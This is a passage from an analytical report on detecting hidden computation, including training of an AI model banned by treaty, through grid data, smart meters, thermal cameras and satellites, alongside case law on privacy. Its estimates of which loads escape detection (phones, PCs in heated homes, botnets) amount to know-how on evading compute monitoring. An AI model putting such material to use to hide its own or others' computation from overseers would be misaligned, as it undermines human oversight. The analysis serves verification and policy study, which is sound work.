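Malaysian authorities search street by street instead. In *Bitcoin miners hunted after stealing US$1 bil of electricity from Malaysia grid*, Weeks, Chan and Ismail describe drones with thermal cameras flying over rows of shops and abandoned houses. A thermal camera measures infrared radiation from a surface, so it shows a warm roof or air vent rather than the machines inside. Police on the ground carry handheld sensors that detect irregular power use. These typically clamp around a cable and measure its current. If the cable carries much more than the meter records, someone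 has bypassed the meter.

Neighbours supply some of the leads. Residents complained about strange bird noises, and officers found that miners were playing nature recordings to cover the roar of their cooling fans. Miners also move between empty buildings and install heat shields, which can hide a hot roof from a drone. The heat still has to leave the building somewhere, or the machines will overheat.

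Hidden crypto miners have to conceal a lot of heat. In July 2026, police in the state of Johor raided four rented premises where 71 machines had been running for about a month, according to DW's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026). That is an average of about 18 machines per premises, which together give off 59 kilowatts of heat, as much as 39 ordinary room heaters.

In Iran, mining machines sometimes disrupt the power supply. A farm with 108 machines in an abandoned factory near Ahvaz caused voltage drops across the area, and residents complained. Tavanir pays up to 200 million tomans (about $2,300) for a useful tip.

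Mexican authorities used thermal drones in the mountains of Puebla state, and in September 2026 they dismantled a mining farm that had tapped electricity from a hydroelectric dam. unomasuno's *Desmantelan en Puebla una granja de criptomonedas conectada ilegalmente a una presa* (2026) reported about 300 machines, though later accounts put the number at more than 1,000. The state's security chief said that miners choose remote places because of mining's electricity use and noise, and that this had alerted the police.

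The investigators then used drones to look for similar sites nearby and found a second farm in November, according to Aristegui Noticias' *Desmantelan otra granja de criptomonedas en la Sierra Norte de Puebla* (2026). El Imparcial's *Puebla encuentra una segunda granja de criptomonedas en menos de dos meses* (2026) reports that it had 50 machines and was 4.3 kilometres from the first. The drones were searching a small area already under suspicion, so their success is little evidence of how well they would search a whole country.

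### The same searches with phones

A phone running a hidden job at 3 watts draws about a thousandth as much power as a mining machine. If the phone runs the job for only six hours a night, the mining machine uses about 4,400 times as much energy per day. The table shows how many phones would match the loads in three of the searches, assuming 3.3 kilowatts per mining machine.

| Search | Hidden load | Mining machines | Phones at 3 W |
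|---|---|---|---|
| Second farm in Puebla | 165 kW | 50 | 55,000 |
| Al-Wafrah, highest estimate | 12.7 MW | 3,800 | 4.2 million |
| Iran, June 2025, if all of the fall was mining | 2,400 MW | 720,000 | 800 million |

Nearly all of Kuwait's roughly 5 million residents would have to lend a phone to match the mining load of 100 homes. Five phones in one Al-Wafrah home would add 15 watts to an average load of nearly 7,000, so the ministry would have no reason to inspect the home. The phones would make no noise, and their owners would be paying for the electricity. A drone could not distinguish their heat from that of a lamp or a television.

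Gaming PCs are an intermediate case. Eleven of them drawing 300 watts each use as much power as one mining machine, so a room full of them might attract attention, but one in a bedroom would not.

### Switching off the network as a test

Cutting the network lets an observer compare demand just before and just after the cut, instead of comparing it with an estimated baseline. If ordinary demand is B₁ before and B₂ after, and a share s of the hidden load H stops, then

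fall in demand = sH + (B₁ − B₂).

Baseline error cancels out, as it does when many devices start at once. Only the change in ordinary demand between the two readings matters, and that change is small if the readings are taken close together. The operator can also repeat the cut at random times and average the results.

Suppose ordinary demand is 40,000 MW, and the uncertainty in how it changes during a cut is 400 MW, or 1% of demand. Averaging 16 independent cuts reduces this uncertainty to 100 MW. A hidden load of 300 MW would stand out by three standard deviations, whereas passive observation with a baseline known to within 1% could reliably detect only loads above 800 MW. But 300 MW is still the power draw of 100 million phones, which is more than the population of Iran.

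Repeating the cut doesn't remove its effect on ordinary demand. Offices may send people home, and people at home may turn on the television. Comparing a region that loses its connection with one that keeps it would correct for the weather, but not for these reactions.

Some hidden jobs would also keep running during an internet cut. A Folding@home client can work for hours or days on what it has already downloaded, so an hour offline would hardly affect it. A program could also run useless calculations during the cut to keep its power draw constant. Other jobs could stay online through satellite connections, because Iran's shutdowns rely on gateways that the state controls. In September 2026, a deputy communications minister said that if Starlink became widespread, the government would have to cut the electricity instead. That would stop every device on the grid, so it couldn't be used to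 detect mining.

A long internet outage is too expensive to be a realistic deliberate test. Iran's communications minister put the damage to the digital economy from the June 2025 restrictions at about $170 million in a month, according to Iran International. He said employment in the sector, which supports roughly 10 million people, fell by 30% during the war. Iran had cut the internet for security reasons, so the information about miners was a by-product. A shorter outage would cost less, but even an hour without internet could interrupt card payments and hospital systems. Blocking only the addresses of known mining pools would cause much less disruption but would miss any job that used other servers.

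## Could a smart meter reveal computing inside one home?

Kuwait's electricity ministry could find homes that were mining cryptocurrency from their meter readings, but one gaming PC adds much less to a home's electricity use. Still, a smart meter records when a home uses electricity as well as how much, so its data could in principle show loads that are too small to notice in a monthly bill.

### What the meter records

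A smart meter measures voltage and current continuously, but usually stores only the energy used in each interval. *Appliance Detection Using Very Low-Frequency Smart Meter Time Series* (Petralia, Charpentier and colleagues, 2023) reports that this interval is 10 to 60 minutes for most installed meters, and that half an hour is one of the standard settings. Researchers often use equipment that records much more frequently. The table compares a typical meter with two public collections of British household data, REFIT and UK-DALE.

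| Source | Homes | Time between readings of the home's total | Readings per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical smart meter | | 30 minutes | 48 |
| REFIT | 20 | 8 seconds | 10,800 |
| UK-DALE | 5 | 1/16,000 of a second | 1.4 billion |

The REFIT and UK-DALE datasets also include readings from separate meters on individual appliances. These readings show which appliances were running, so researchers can check guesses made from the home's total power use.

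### Separating the appliances

Load disaggregation began with George Hart's work at MIT in the 1980s. Hart (1992), in *Nonintrusive appliance load monitoring*, treats a home's total power as a sum:

P(t) = a₁(t)P₁ + a₂(t)P₂ + … + aₙ(t)Pₙ + e(t).

P(t) is the home's total power at time t, and P₁ to Pₙ are the power draws of its n appliances. Each a is 1 when its appliance is on and 0 when it is off. The error term e(t) covers everything else, such as unlisted appliances and small changes in the power that listed ones draw. The task is to find the on-off states that best explain the total.

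Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical. Twenty appliances can be on or off in about a million combinations, and many of these give nearly the same total. Hart's monitor instead detects sudden steps in the total. In Hart's example, a 250-watt fridge raises the total by 250 watts when it switches on and lowers it by the same amount when it switches off.

The monitor also measures reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and a device such as a motor without being used up. Hart's fridge adds 200 units of it and a plain heater adds almost none, so the two look different even if they draw the same wattage. Hart warned early on that the method could be used for surveillance, in *Residential Energy Monitoring and Computerized Surveillance via Utility Power Flows*. Courts have since ruled on who may see meter data.

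### A fridge, a kettle and a gaming PC

Suppose a home contains only a fridge that draws 100 watts, a kettle that draws 2,700 watts and a gaming PC that draws 300 watts while it runs a hidden job. If the meter took a reading every second, an observer would see these steps in the home's power use between 19:00 and 19:30.

| Time | Total after the step | Step | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19:00 | 100 W | +100 W | Fridge starts |
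| 19:06 | 400 W | +300 W | PC starts |
| 19:10 | 3,100 W | +2,700 W | Kettle starts |
| 19:13 | 400 W | −2,700 W | Kettle stops |
| 19:20 | 300 W | −100 W | Fridge stops |

Three appliances have eight possible combinations of states, and here their total power draws are all at least 100 watts apart. The observer can therefore identify every state if the error term stays below 50 watts.

A half-hourly meter would store a single number for the same period, 288 watt-hours. The fridge used 33 of those, the PC 120 and the kettle 135. If the PC had been off and the kettle had run for another 2 minutes and 40 seconds, the reading would have been the same.

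A long series of half-hourly readings is more informative. If the PC ran from midnight to six, it would add 150 watt-hours to each of twelve consecutive readings, a pattern that kettle use is unlikely to explain. The observer would then know that something was running but could not identify it.

### Why computers are hard to recognise

In the example, the PC is either on or off, but a real PC draws more power when it has more work to do. Hart divides appliances into those that are on or off, those with several distinct settings, such as washing machines, and those whose power varies continuously, such as dimmed lights. A PC in ordinary use behaves much like the last group, which he considers difficult because they don't produce clear steps. A hidden job could also start while the owner was using the PC, and would then only change the level of a load that was already rising and falling.

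Computers also use the same type of power supply as many other devices, including televisions and phone chargers. These switched-mode power supplies convert mains electricity by switching it on and off very quickly. Gül (2021), in *The Detection of Illicit Cryptocurrency Mining Farms in Electrical Distribution Systems*, proposes looking for two traces that they leave on the power line. One is harmonics, which are currents at multiples of the mains frequency, such as 150 and 250 hertz on a 50-hertz grid. The other is electrical noise, which extends to much higher frequencies.

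Gül cites measurements of this noise between 30 kilohertz and 50 megahertz. A desktop computer raised it by up to 55 decibels above the background, a factor of about 300,000 in power, while a laptop charger raised it by up to 15 decibels, a factor of about 30. A meter can capture frequencies only up to half its sampling rate. UK-DALE's 16,000 samples a second therefore capture harmonics up to 8 kilohertz but none of this noise, and half-hourly totals capture neither the harmonics nor the noise. The approach also suits a mining farm better than a home, because nearly all of a farm's electricity goes to computers.

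Small devices are hard to detect because their power draw can be smaller than the error in estimating what larger appliances use. *Enhancing Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring with Features Extracted by Independent Component Analysis* (2025) notes that low-power appliances such as chargers count as noise when high-power appliances are running, so accuracy should fall as more appliances run at once. A phone drawing 3 watts would be hard to detect even alongside a fridge. In nearly all the REFIT homes with a separately metered fridge, the fridge drew between 53 and 117 watts while running, so an observer who assumed a typical fridge could easily be wrong by 30 watts, ten times the phone's draw.

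### How well does it work on real homes?

Petralia and colleagues trained eleven programs to recognise 13 types of appliance, including computers and kitchen appliances, from half-hourly data. For REFIT and UK-DALE, the programs had to detect whether an appliance had run at any time on a given day. For an Irish trial with 4,225 homes and two sets of customers of the French electricity company EDF, the programs had to detect whether a household owned the appliance, as reported in a questionnaire.

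They scored the programs by macro F1. For each answer, "present" or "absent", F1 combines the share of times the program was right when it gave that answer with the share of real cases it found. Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, and a perfect program scores 1. The last column below gives the approximate score from tossing a coin, calculated from the share of test cases in which the appliance was present.

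| Appliance | Data | Best score | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | REFIT | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Desktop computer | Irish trial | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Desktop computer | EDF, first set | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Desktop computer | EDF, second set | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Kettle | REFIT | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Kettle | UK-DALE | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Water heater | EDF, first set | 0.84 | 0.49 |

A computer is easier to detect than a kettle that draws ten times as much power, because it may run for hours. The kettle runs for only a few minutes, so a half-hourly reading averages out its brief spike. With one reading a minute, the best kettle score rose by about 0.2. A hidden job that ran all night would also be easier to detect because of its duration.

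These scores are probably optimistic, because each is the best score from up to eleven programs on the same test. In the Irish and French data, a program may also have learned the habits of households that own computers, such as using more electricity in the evening. That would help it identify which households own a computer, but not whether the computer is running a hidden job.

Some of the newest research does not try to detect computers. Ombiro (2026), in *Non-intrusive appliance state detection in unseen homes using classical machine learning*, used REFIT's 8-second readings to decide moment by moment whether a fridge, kettle, microwave, dishwasher or washing machine was on. *Multi-Appliance Non-Intrusive Load Monitoring via Label-Preserving Aggregate Recomposition and Prediction Consistency* (2026) covers the same five appliances, using data from REFIT and UK-DALE.

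When Ombiro tested programs on homes whose data was used in training, the average F1 was 0.548. On homes left out of the training data, it fell to 0.447. A program would score about the same if it detected 45% of the moments when an appliance was on and 45% of its "on" readings were correct. A small neural network scored only slightly higher, at 0.450, or 0.496 after calibration. The average gives more weight to appliances that are on more often, so it probably reflects the fridge more than the kettle.

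Someone looking for hidden computers would be in the harder situation, because they would have no training data from the homes being searched. Accuracy alone also means little. The kettle in the typical REFIT home is on 0.71% of the time, so a program that always answered "off" would be right more than 99% of the time.

### Finding miners in meter data

According to Shakoor's *A Survey of Different Methods for Miner Detection* (2024), a home miner with a single machine is fairly easy to notice because the electricity company can compare the home's consumption with the same period a year earlier. This comparison fails if the miner bypasses the meter. It can also fail at a factory that shuts down part of its production line and mines with the electricity saved.

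Shakoor says that methods based on detailed meter data have a high rate of false alarms, because water pumps and electric heaters can look like mining machines. In *Illegal Miner Detection based on Pattern Mining*, Amiri and Askari (2022) report the same problem at Iranian electricity companies, where many normal customers behaved very much like customers with miners.

Simorgh, Khandani and Amiri (2025), in *Illegal Miner Detection based on Dynamic Mode Decomposition and Unsupervised Machine Learning*, tested detection on 58 customers of an electricity company in Iran's Markazi province, 41 of whom had miners. The meters recorded power, reactive power and related quantities every 15 minutes. Programs that sorted the customers into two groups without labelled examples reached 74% accuracy, and programs trained on labelled examples reached 85%.

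The 74% accuracy is barely better than calling every customer a miner, which would have been right 71% of the time. Simorgh and colleagues do not state a false alarm rate. At 74% accuracy, about 15 of the 58 customers were misclassified. If all 15 were false alarms, the rate would be 88%, because only 17 customers were not mining. If none were, it would be zero. The charts show that the extra calculations that raised the accuracy also produced more false alarms.

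A sample of 17 normal customers is too small to establish a low false alarm rate. Even if a program correctly cleared all 17, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 16%. Showing that the rate was below 1% would take about 300 normal customers with no false alarms.

South Ural State University in Russia has put a method for detecting miners into smart meters. www1.ru's *Russian Miners Face Hard Times* (2025) reports 98% accuracy in a trial covering nine cities in the Chelyabinsk region. The method forecasts a household's electricity use from factors such as the weather and the family's circumstances, so the 98% may be the accuracy of the forecasts rather than of the detection. The article gives no false alarm rate. The miners it describes connect up to 200 kilowatts under household contracts, enough for about 67 machines at 3 kilowatts each. A much cruder method could detect loads that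 large.

### False alarms in 30 million homes

In a country of 30 million homes, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of normal homes would produce about 300,000 false alarms. That error rate would be much lower than any the Iranian study could demonstrate.

How many of the flags are right depends on how common hidden computing is. If a share q of homes have it, the detector finds a share d of those and it wrongly flags a share f of the others, then

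share of flags that are right = qd / (qd + (1 − q)f).

The table assumes that the detector finds 90% of the hidden computers.

| Homes with hidden computing | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2,700 | 300,000 | 0.9% |
| 30,000 | 27,000 | 300,000 | 8% |
| 1 million | 900,000 | 290,000 | 76% |

In the middle row, inspectors would visit about twelve homes to find one they were looking for. If each visit took an hour, visiting the wrongly flagged homes alone would take 170 inspectors a year.

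Retesting the flagged homes helps less than it seems. A second test would cut 300,000 wrong flags to 3,000 if it were independent of the first, but a household with a heated aquarium would probably be flagged both times because the aquarium would still be drawing power.

The total number of flags might reveal a hidden job even if most individual flags were wrong. With 30,000 hidden computers, the total would rise by about 27,000, while chance would typically change it by only about 550. But baseline error could again hide the increase. If the true false alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.9% to 1.1%, the expected number of wrong flags would be uncertain by 30,000 in either direction, which is more than the increase.

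### What remains visible at each size

The random variation in a home's hourly use, about 600 watts in the Californian data used earlier, allows a rough comparison of three loads. To reach three times the random variation in the average, a load of p watts needs about

n = (3 × 600 / p)²

independent hourly readings. This assumes that the observer knows exactly what the home would use without the hidden load, and that the load doesn't simply replace electric heating.

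| Hidden load | Added to a half-hourly reading | Energy in a day | Hourly readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 3 kW | 1,500 Wh | 72 kWh | 1 |
| PC at 300 W for six hours a night | 150 Wh | 1.8 kWh | 36 |
| Phone at 3 W for six hours a night | 1.5 Wh | 0.018 kWh | 360,000 |

**A constant 3 kilowatts** would nearly quadruple the consumption of an average home in the Californian data. The increase would show on any smart meter within hours and be obvious even on a monthly bill. The readings would look the same for a mining machine and an electric heater left on, but a heater on a thermostat would normally use less on warm days.

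Detecting the PC would take between six nights and five weeks, depending on how independent the hours within one night are. The home's own readings from before the job started would be the best comparison, since a home's electricity use at three in the morning tends to be low and fairly regular. More frequent readings could show when the load started and stopped, which might rule out a fridge or a heater that switches on and off. But a PC running a hidden job would look much like a PC running a game.

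The phone uses as much electricity in a night as a kettle does in 24 seconds. Even if the six hourly readings each night were independent, the observer would need more than 160 years of readings to detect that use.

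## Could heat give away a computer in a home, and may the police look?

Police in Malaysia and Mexico use thermal drones to look for mining farms. The drones would have much more trouble finding a single computer in a heated house, because the thermostat keeps the walls and roof at almost the same temperature whether or not the computer is running.

### How a thermostat hides a computer

In winter, a house loses heat at a rate that depends on how much warmer it is inside than outside:

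heat loss = K × (T_in − T_out).

K measures how easily heat escapes from the whole house. Suppose it is 200 watts per degree. If the house is at 20 °C and the air outside is at 0 °C, the house loses 4 kilowatts, and something inside has to supply the same amount to keep the temperature steady. If a computer gives off 1 kilowatt, the thermostat cuts the heating to 3 kilowatts.

The outer surface of a wall settles at about

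T_wall = T_out + U × (T_in − T_out) / h,

where U is the heat that passes through each square metre of wall per degree of difference, and h is the heat that each square metre of the surface gives up to the air per degree. For an insulated wall, U might be 0.5 watts. In a light wind, h is about 25 watts. The wall's surface is then 0.4 °C warmer than the air. The source of the heat doesn't appear in either formula, so the wall looks the same with the computer as without it.

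The electricity meter may still show the computer, depending on how the house is heated. A heat pump, which moves heat indoors from the outside air, delivers roughly 3 kilowatts of heat for each kilowatt of electricity. An air conditioner moves heat the other way with about the same efficiency. The table assumes the house needs 4 kilowatts of heating in winter or cooling in summer, and leaves out all other appliances.

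| Season and equipment | Electricity without the computer | Electricity with a 1 kW computer | Change at the meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter, plain electric heaters | 4 kW | 4 kW | None |
| Winter, heat pump | 1.33 kW | 2 kW | +0.67 kW |
| Winter, gas boiler | 0 kW | 1 kW | +1 kW |
| Summer, air conditioner | 1.33 kW | 2.67 kW | +1.33 kW |

When a computer helps heat a home that has a gas boiler, gas use falls by about as much as electricity use rises. A company that supplies both could notice this change, but a new electric heater would produce the same readings.

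In summer, the walls again look the same, because the air conditioner holds the indoor temperature steady. The extra heat comes out of the outdoor unit, which releases 6.67 kilowatts instead of 5.33. A thermal camera could show that the unit was running hard, but not whether the reason was a computer, a lower thermostat setting or a house full of guests.

The thermostat can only hide as much heat as the house needs. In this example, the house needs 1 kilowatt when it is 15 °C outside, so on warmer days a 1-kilowatt computer would overheat the rooms unless somebody opened a window or switched on the air conditioning. A farm of ten mining machines gives off 33 kilowatts, which the house could absorb without overheating only if it were −145 °C outside. Mining farms therefore need powerful fans and hot exhaust vents, which a camera can detect.

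A computer warms an unheated space because no thermostat turns down other heating to compensate. Suppose a garage loses 50 watts for each degree Celsius it is warmer than the outside air, and its thin roof has a U-value of 2 watts per square metre per degree.

| Device in the garage | Rise in air temperature | Rise in roof temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kW computer | 20 °C | 1.6 °C |
| Gaming PC at 300 W | 6 °C | 0.5 °C |
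| Computer at 42 W | 0.8 °C | 0.07 °C |
| Phone at 3 W | 0.06 °C | 0.005 °C |

A good handheld camera can distinguish surfaces that differ by less than 0.1 °C, so the gaming PC should be visible in principle. But damp patches, gaps in the insulation and reflections of the cold night sky can easily change a roof's apparent temperature by more than half a degree, so the observer would need to know how warm that roof normally looks. A freezer or tumble dryer would also warm the garage.

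### Computers sold as heaters

Several companies use heat from computers in place of conventional heating. The British company heata attaches a server to a home's hot-water cylinder, so that work for cloud-computing customers heats the water. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Startups are installing tiny data centers in people's homes* that heata has installed units in about 100 homes and says it has saved about 1 gigawatt-hour of energy. The company attributes 70% of the saving to reduced use of home heating systems and the rest to reduced cooling in data centers.

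A heata unit's power can't be very high, because a household needs a limited amount of hot water. Heating 120 litres a day, roughly what a British household uses, by 40 °C takes 5.6 kWh, an average of about 230 watts. That is similar to the extra draw of a gaming PC running a hidden job. The company says it has produced 8 million litres of hot water and that homes have saved 0.7 gigawatt-hours. Heating that much water by 40 °C would take only about 0.37 gigawatt-hours. Inefficient boilers may explain some of the difference.

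The Welsh company Thermify replaces the whole boiler. Its HeatHub, about the size of a dishwasher, contains 500 Raspberry Pi computers in a bath of oil, according to the investment firm EQT. Each Raspberry Pi is the size of a bank card and draws perhaps 5 to 10 watts when busy, so the unit should give off 2.5 to 5 kilowatts, enough for the house in the example above. The London Society's *HeatHubs* describes a retired couple in Essex who have one in their garden shed and pay £40 to £60 a month for heating. When EQT wrote about it, Thermify had completed a trial and was raising money to sell the product more widely. In France, Qarnot has made electric radiators of roughly 500 watts that use computer processors as their heating elements.

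The computing in these systems isn't hidden, but they show that heat from computers can replace ordinary heating. A heata spokesperson told Rogelberg that homes need heating whether or not they have a server. But Robert Davies, a physicist at Utah State University, estimates that only 2% to 3% of homes could realistically get their heat from systems like these, partly because the need is seasonal. That limits the market for purpose-built heaters, but any PC in a heated room already replaces some of the heating.

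The Californian company Span instead puts its computers in cabinets on the outside walls of homes, where they release their heat into the open air. Rogelberg reports that Span has installed prototypes and plans to add more than a gigawatt of capacity a year from 2027. Assuming each cabinet draws 10 kilowatts, more than 100,000 homes a year would get one. Anyone using a thermal camera to search for illicit computers would have to rule out all of these warm cabinets.

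### Kyllo's garage

Even where a thermal camera could find something, the law may forbid the police to use it. The leading U.S. case is the Supreme Court's *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). William Elliott, a federal agent, suspected Danny Kyllo of growing cannabis in his home, part of a triplex in Florence, Oregon. Growing cannabis indoors usually requires high-intensity lamps, which give off a lot of heat. At 3:20 a.m. on 16 January 1992, when the roofs had had all night to lose the sun's heat, Elliott and a colleague scanned the triplex from a car. The scan took a few minutes and showed that the roof over Kyllo's garage and one side wall were hotter than the rest of his home and much hotter than the neighbouring units.

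A judge issued a search warrant based on the scan, tips from informants and Kyllo's electricity bills. Agents found more than 100 marijuana plants inside the home. Kyllo argued that the scan was itself a search. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and police normally need a warrant to search a home.

The Court agreed with him, five to four. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that police conduct a search when they use technology to learn something about the inside of a home that they could otherwise have learned only by entering it, at least if the technology is "not in general public use". The government argued that the camera recorded only heat on the outside of the house. Scalia replied that a powerful microphone also picks up only the sound that leaves a house, and the Court had already ruled in 1967 that police needed a warrant to record sound from outside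 a phone booth. The government also argued that blurry patches of heat revealed nothing intimate. Scalia answered that in a home "all details are intimate details", and that even this crude camera might show when somebody took a bath each night.

In his dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens distinguished between seeing through a wall and drawing conclusions from what is on its outer surface. In his view, heat enters the public domain when it leaves a building, just as cooking smells do. A passer-by might notice that snow melts faster on one part of a roof, and a neighbour could let an officer hold a thermometer near the wall. He thought the few people who produce unusual amounts of heat and want to hide it could insulate their homes.

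Stevens was right that the camera measured only the outside of the house. But the agents scanned it to find out about the lamps inside, and the hot garage roof was useful to them only as evidence of those lamps.

### Thermal cameras for phones

Stevens also objected to the phrase "general public use". The Court didn't say how much use would be enough, and he thought it perverse that people would lose protection as intrusive devices became more common. He noted that the manufacturer had made nearly a thousand cameras of the model used on Kyllo's home and 4,000 to 5,000 of its predecessor, and that anyone could rent one by phone. Scalia replied that thermal imaging was clearly not "routine" and declined to reconsider the criterion.

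It is harder to be so confident now. In 2014, the company FLIR began selling a phone-mounted thermal camera for about $350, and many cheaper models have followed. Home inspectors use them to find missing insulation. Thermal cameras are probably in "general public use" if that means an ordinary person can easily buy one, but probably not if it means people routinely point them at other people's houses. Scalia supported the phrase with a 1986 case in which the Court let police look into a back garden from a plane, because private and commercial flights were already routine. That suggests that what people actually do with a technology matters, as well as whether they can get it. Because he wrote "at least," a court could also require a warrant even if everyone owned a thermal camera.

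Canada's Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *R. v. Tessling* (2004). The police had flown over Walter Tessling's property with a thermal camera, without a warrant. They used the image and informants' tips to get a warrant to search his home, where they found cannabis and guns. The judges ruled unanimously that the flight was not a search under Canada's Charter of Rights, because the image showed only that some parts of the building were warmer than others. It couldn't show what caused the heat, and it revealed nothing about Tessling's private life.

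The Canadian judges limited their ruling to what the cameras could do at the time, so better cameras could strengthen privacy protection in Canada. In the United States, protection could weaken if the cameras become more common.

### Naperville and Sacramento

Scalia's majority did not question the agents' use of Kyllo's electricity bills, and Stevens cited subpoenaed utility records as an example of information from which police may draw conclusions. Those records were traditional bills, whereas a smart meter that records every 15 minutes takes 2,880 readings in a 30-day month.

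The city of Naperville, Illinois, owns its electricity company and installed such meters without letting residents refuse them. A residents' group sued. In 2018 a federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, ruled in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* that collecting the readings was a search, because the readings reveal what happens inside a home at least as well as the heat image in Kyllo did. The court rejected the argument that residents had voluntarily shared the data, since they had no realistic way to live without electricity.

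But the court found the search reasonable, so the city didn't need a warrant. The city collected the data to run its grid rather than to investigate crime, and it had promised not to give customers' data to the police without a warrant or court order. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the city took readings more often or made them easier for the police to get.

SMUD, Sacramento's publicly owned electricity company, gave its data to the police. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group whose lawyers represented the plaintiffs, police asked SMUD several times a year to search the records of its 650,000 customers for homes that might be growing cannabis. EFF says SMUD looked for high monthly use and certain patterns in the hourly readings, and passed on more than 33,000 tips over more than a decade. If each tip concerned a different household,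 that would be about one customer in twenty.

One of the plaintiffs, Alfonso Nguyen, says deputies came to his home twice. In his account, published by EFF, a deputy on the first visit pushed his wheelchair aside to search without a warrant. On the second visit, deputies accused him of growing cannabis, which he says he has never done, and said SMUD had told them he used too much electricity. EFF also alleges that the program targeted Asian residents, and that a police official removed non-Asian names from one of SMUD's lists before passing it on.

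SMUD (2025) argued that it had to share usage data when the police requested it, that the data belonged to the company, and that customers had consented and could opt out of smart meters. In its *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026), dated 8 January, the Sacramento County Superior Court found that SMUD had broken a California privacy law by handing over names, addresses and usage for whole zip codes at regular intervals. The police made these requests on a form that SMUD had written and preprinted with a statement that there was an "ongoing investigation". The court ordered SMUD to stop such disclosures unless an investigation is actually under way.

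The plaintiffs lost their claim that the program violated the search-and-seizure clause of California's constitution, as well as all their claims against the city. The decision therefore rests on a state law that California's legislature could change. SMUD then asked the court to strike or reduce the plaintiffs' claim for costs in its *Notice of Motion to Strike or, Alternatively, to Tax Costs* (2026). EFF requested about $2.1 million in its *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026), with a hearing set for 24 April.

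### The Supreme Court on searching everyone nearby

In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled on another kind of mass search. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police obtained a "geofence warrant", which required Google to provide information about phones that had been near the scene. That information led them to Okello Chatrie. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026) reports that the Court held that police conducted a search when they acquired his location records, even though Google held them.

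The vote was 6 to 3. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Justice Elena Kagan's opinion that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do". Using electricity is at least as ordinary, so the decision weakens the argument that customers lose their privacy by letting a company meter them. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) reports that the police had obtained only two hours of data, so the decision also makes it harder to defend a search as too brief to matter. But Chatrie's case concerned location, and the Court has not ruled on smart meters.

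The Court also left it to lower courts to decide whether the geofence warrant met the constitutional requirements, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. A warrant requires probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime, and it must specify what the police may search. A warrant for all the meters in a city would raise the same question on a much larger scale.

Lower courts still disagree about mass data searches. Nishar and Crocker (2026), in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*, report that a California trial court dismissed a challenge to San Jose's warrantless searches of its licence-plate records. According to their title, a federal court has ruled that automated licence-plate readers are mass surveillance.

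### Could a government screen every home?

Supporters of screening could argue that the electricity company already has the readings, and that a program could check them without anyone looking at the records of homes it didn't flag. Stevens thought monitoring heat and other emissions from homes for hazards was a reasonable public service, and the same argument could apply to electricity. If the hidden computers were training an AI model that a treaty had banned, the public interest would also be much greater than in the search for cannabis.

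The purpose of a search matters in American law. The Supreme Court has allowed police to stop every driver at a checkpoint to look for drunk driving, which is an immediate danger on the road, but not to look for drugs, which it considered ordinary crime control. A government would probably describe a search for banned computation as a safety inspection. The Naperville ruling gives that approach some support, but the city's program was reasonable partly because the city promised to keep the data from the police. A screening program that sent lists of addresses to the police would lose that advantage.

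Opponents can point out that screening treats everyone as a suspect. Hourly readings can show when people sleep, shower or leave home, whether or not they have a hidden computer. As the Sacramento program showed, a false alarm can also bring armed officers to someone's door. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of SMUD's customers, each screening would produce about 6,500 false alarms.

False alarms also make it harder for the police to get permission to search homes when hidden computers are rare. In the earlier example of 30 million homes, 8% of the flags were right if 30,000 homes had hidden computers, and 76% were right if a million did. American courts avoid putting a number on probable cause, but 8% would probably be too low to justify entering a home, while 76% might well be enough.

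A search is proportionate if its benefits justify the intrusion and no milder method would work as well. Screening for mining farms might pass that test because they are large enough to detect. But monthly bills or measurements for a whole street can often reveal them with much less intrusion. Screening for dispersed computation seems hard to justify. It would collect detailed records from every home and still miss a phone running at 3 watts, as well as many PCs in electrically heated houses. If the job ran on a botnet, most of the people it identified would be victims who didn't know their computers were involved.

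A milder option would be for the electricity company to write to the customer without telling the police. The letter could say that the home's electricity use at night had risen and suggest checking for malicious software. A victim would have a reason to cooperate, but an owner who had knowingly lent the computer would learn that the extra use had been noticed.

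## Could satellites see it as waste heat?

A drone's thermal camera covers one street at a time, but satellites measure the temperature of whole cities. In principle, they could look for the combined heat of many small computers without examining any particular home.

### How a satellite measures temperature

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and it gives off more as it gets warmer. The energy leaving each square metre per second is

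E = εσT⁴,

where T is the temperature above absolute zero, σ is a constant and ε is the emissivity, which compares the surface with a perfect emitter. At 27 °C, a perfect emitter gives off about 459 watts per square metre. One more degree adds about 6 watts.

Most thermal satellites measure infrared at wavelengths of around 10 micrometres, where clear air lets most of it through. Software then corrects for water vapour in the air and for the emissivity of the surface. A 1% error in emissivity can shift the calculated temperature by about 0.7 °C. Clouds block the view completely. Even a perfect measurement gives only the temperature of whatever faces the sky, such as roofs, roads and treetops.

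Satellite designers have to trade detail against coverage. A sensor that covers a wide strip of land images each place often but in little detail, while a sharper one usually covers a narrow strip. A sharper image also requires a wider telescope or a shorter wavelength. The British company SatVu uses the shorter mid-wave infrared band, at roughly 3 to 5 micrometres, but reflected sunlight interferes more there during the day.

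| Instrument | Width of one pixel | Pixels per square kilometre | Visits to one place | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODIS | about 1 km | 1 | Every one to two days | One of two satellites retired in December 2026 |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | 100 | About every eight days | Launched in 2013 and 2021 |
| ECOSTRESS | about 70 m | about 200 | Irregular, typically every few days | Installed on the International Space Station in 2018 |
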